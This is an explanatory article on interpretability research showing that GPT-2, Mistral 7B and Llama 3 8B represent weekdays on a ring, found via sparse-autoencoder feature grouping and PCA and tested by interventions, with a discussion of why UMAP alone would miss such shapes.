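Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, discovered the ring of weekdays without t-SNE or UMAP. They used SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and computed the cosine between every pair of feature directions. In the simplest version of their method, they linked pairs whose cosine exceeded a threshold and treated each connected set of features as a group.

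Features are grouped this way because an SAE tends to represent a ring with many directions. Two directions could span the ring's plane, but most points would then need both, and SAE training penalises using extra features for a point. By learning many directions, each for one part of the ring, the SAE can use fewer features for each point. Neighbouring directions have high cosines, so the whole ring ends up in one group.

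PCA on the activation vectors reconstructed from the weekday group showed the days in order around a circle in the second and third components. The first component mainly showed how strongly the features fired, so the full shape was more like a cone. A plot of only the first two components might not have shown the circle.

Looking through several planes for a circle is a form of selection, so Engels and colleagues also scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 with two numerical tests. One finds the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band, which is high if the shape is several lines that are never active together. The other rotates the axes and finds the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gives about the other, which is close to zero for a Gaussian cloud. A ring should have a low share of points in the band and some information at every rotation. In the combined ranking,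 the weekdays came 9th, the years of the 20th century 15th and the months 28th. Under a different way of combining the tests, the months fell to 105th, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

To test whether models use the ring, the team gave them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", pairing each day of the week with durations from one to seven days. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered 8, about what guessing among the seven days would give.

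They then changed the ring inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. If the days are numbered $\alpha = 0, \dots, 6$, the point for each day on an ideal circle is

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

For each layer, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation vector of the day token, reduced to its first five principal components, to this circle. On a prompt about Monday, for example, they moved the vector to the point for Thursday and set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all the prompts. The model tended to answer as if the prompt had said Thursday. In early layers, the effect was almost as large as that of replacing the whole vector with one from a Thursday prompt.

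This experiment used a circle fitted to the task, so it did not directly test the ring from the SAE. The team repeated it in layer 8 of Mistral 7B with the plane from the SAE feature group. They measured the effect as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one. The average was -2.01 with the SAE plane and -2.58 with the fitted circle, so both made the model favour the new answer. When they applied both to layer 6, the SAE plane still worked, averaging -2.32, but the circle fitted in layer 8 had almost no effect.

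The days sat in seven clusters around the ring, with nothing between them. To look for intermediate points, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30, the early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next. This is evidence that the model can represent positions between days, at least in that layer and for those phrases.

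### What a UMAP plot alone would have shown

If a researcher had run UMAP on the reconstructed weekday vectors instead, she would probably have seen seven clusters. Hundreds of vectors for "Monday" lie close together, so nearly all of each one's 15 nearest neighbours would be other Mondays. The order of the clusters on the page would then depend mainly on the starting positions. The plot would have supported the claim that the days are separate groups, which is also clear from the tokens.

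UMAP would have been even less likely to show a circle if it had been run on complete activation vectors. These vectors have 4,096 entries in Mistral 7B and the ring occupies only a plane in that space, so other differences between sentences would influence which vectors are neighbours. A UMAP plot of all the feature directions might have placed the weekday features together and prompted someone to examine them, but the cosines had already grouped these features. The circle appeared only after the researchers reconstructed the activations and projected them linearly.

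GPT-2 and Mistral 7B both have a circle of weekdays in the right order, but GPT-2 cannot do the weekday task, and no plot could have shown this difference. GPT-2 may use its circle for something else, such as predicting which day a text will mention next. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their tests for shapes are statistical and involve no intervention, so a group's high score is not evidence that the model uses it.

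### Structure that the model does not use

Activation vectors can have a shape that no computation in the model depends on. The residual stream is a running total, so a ring that one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, even if no later layer uses it. The data can also produce such a shape. Day length and temperature trace a loop when plotted against each other over a year, because the warmest weeks come after the longest day. A model trained on weather reports might use the two for separate purposes, but its activation vectors would still form a ring of seasons.

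Moving a vector along this ring would change the model's output, since it would change both day length and temperature. An intervention that stays on the ring therefore can't distinguish a model that uses the season from one that uses the two separately. The researcher would have to move vectors off the ring, for example by raising the temperature while keeping the day length fixed, and see whether each affects the output independently.

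Engels and colleagues ran a test of this kind on layer 5 of Mistral 7B. They placed the weekday vector at 100 angles and at distances from the centre of zero to twice the circle's radius, and recorded the model's answer each time. They conclude from the answers that the model reads the day from the angle. The evidence covers one layer and one task. Goodfire calls finding curved shapes "only half the battle", because researchers must still work out how the network computes with them.
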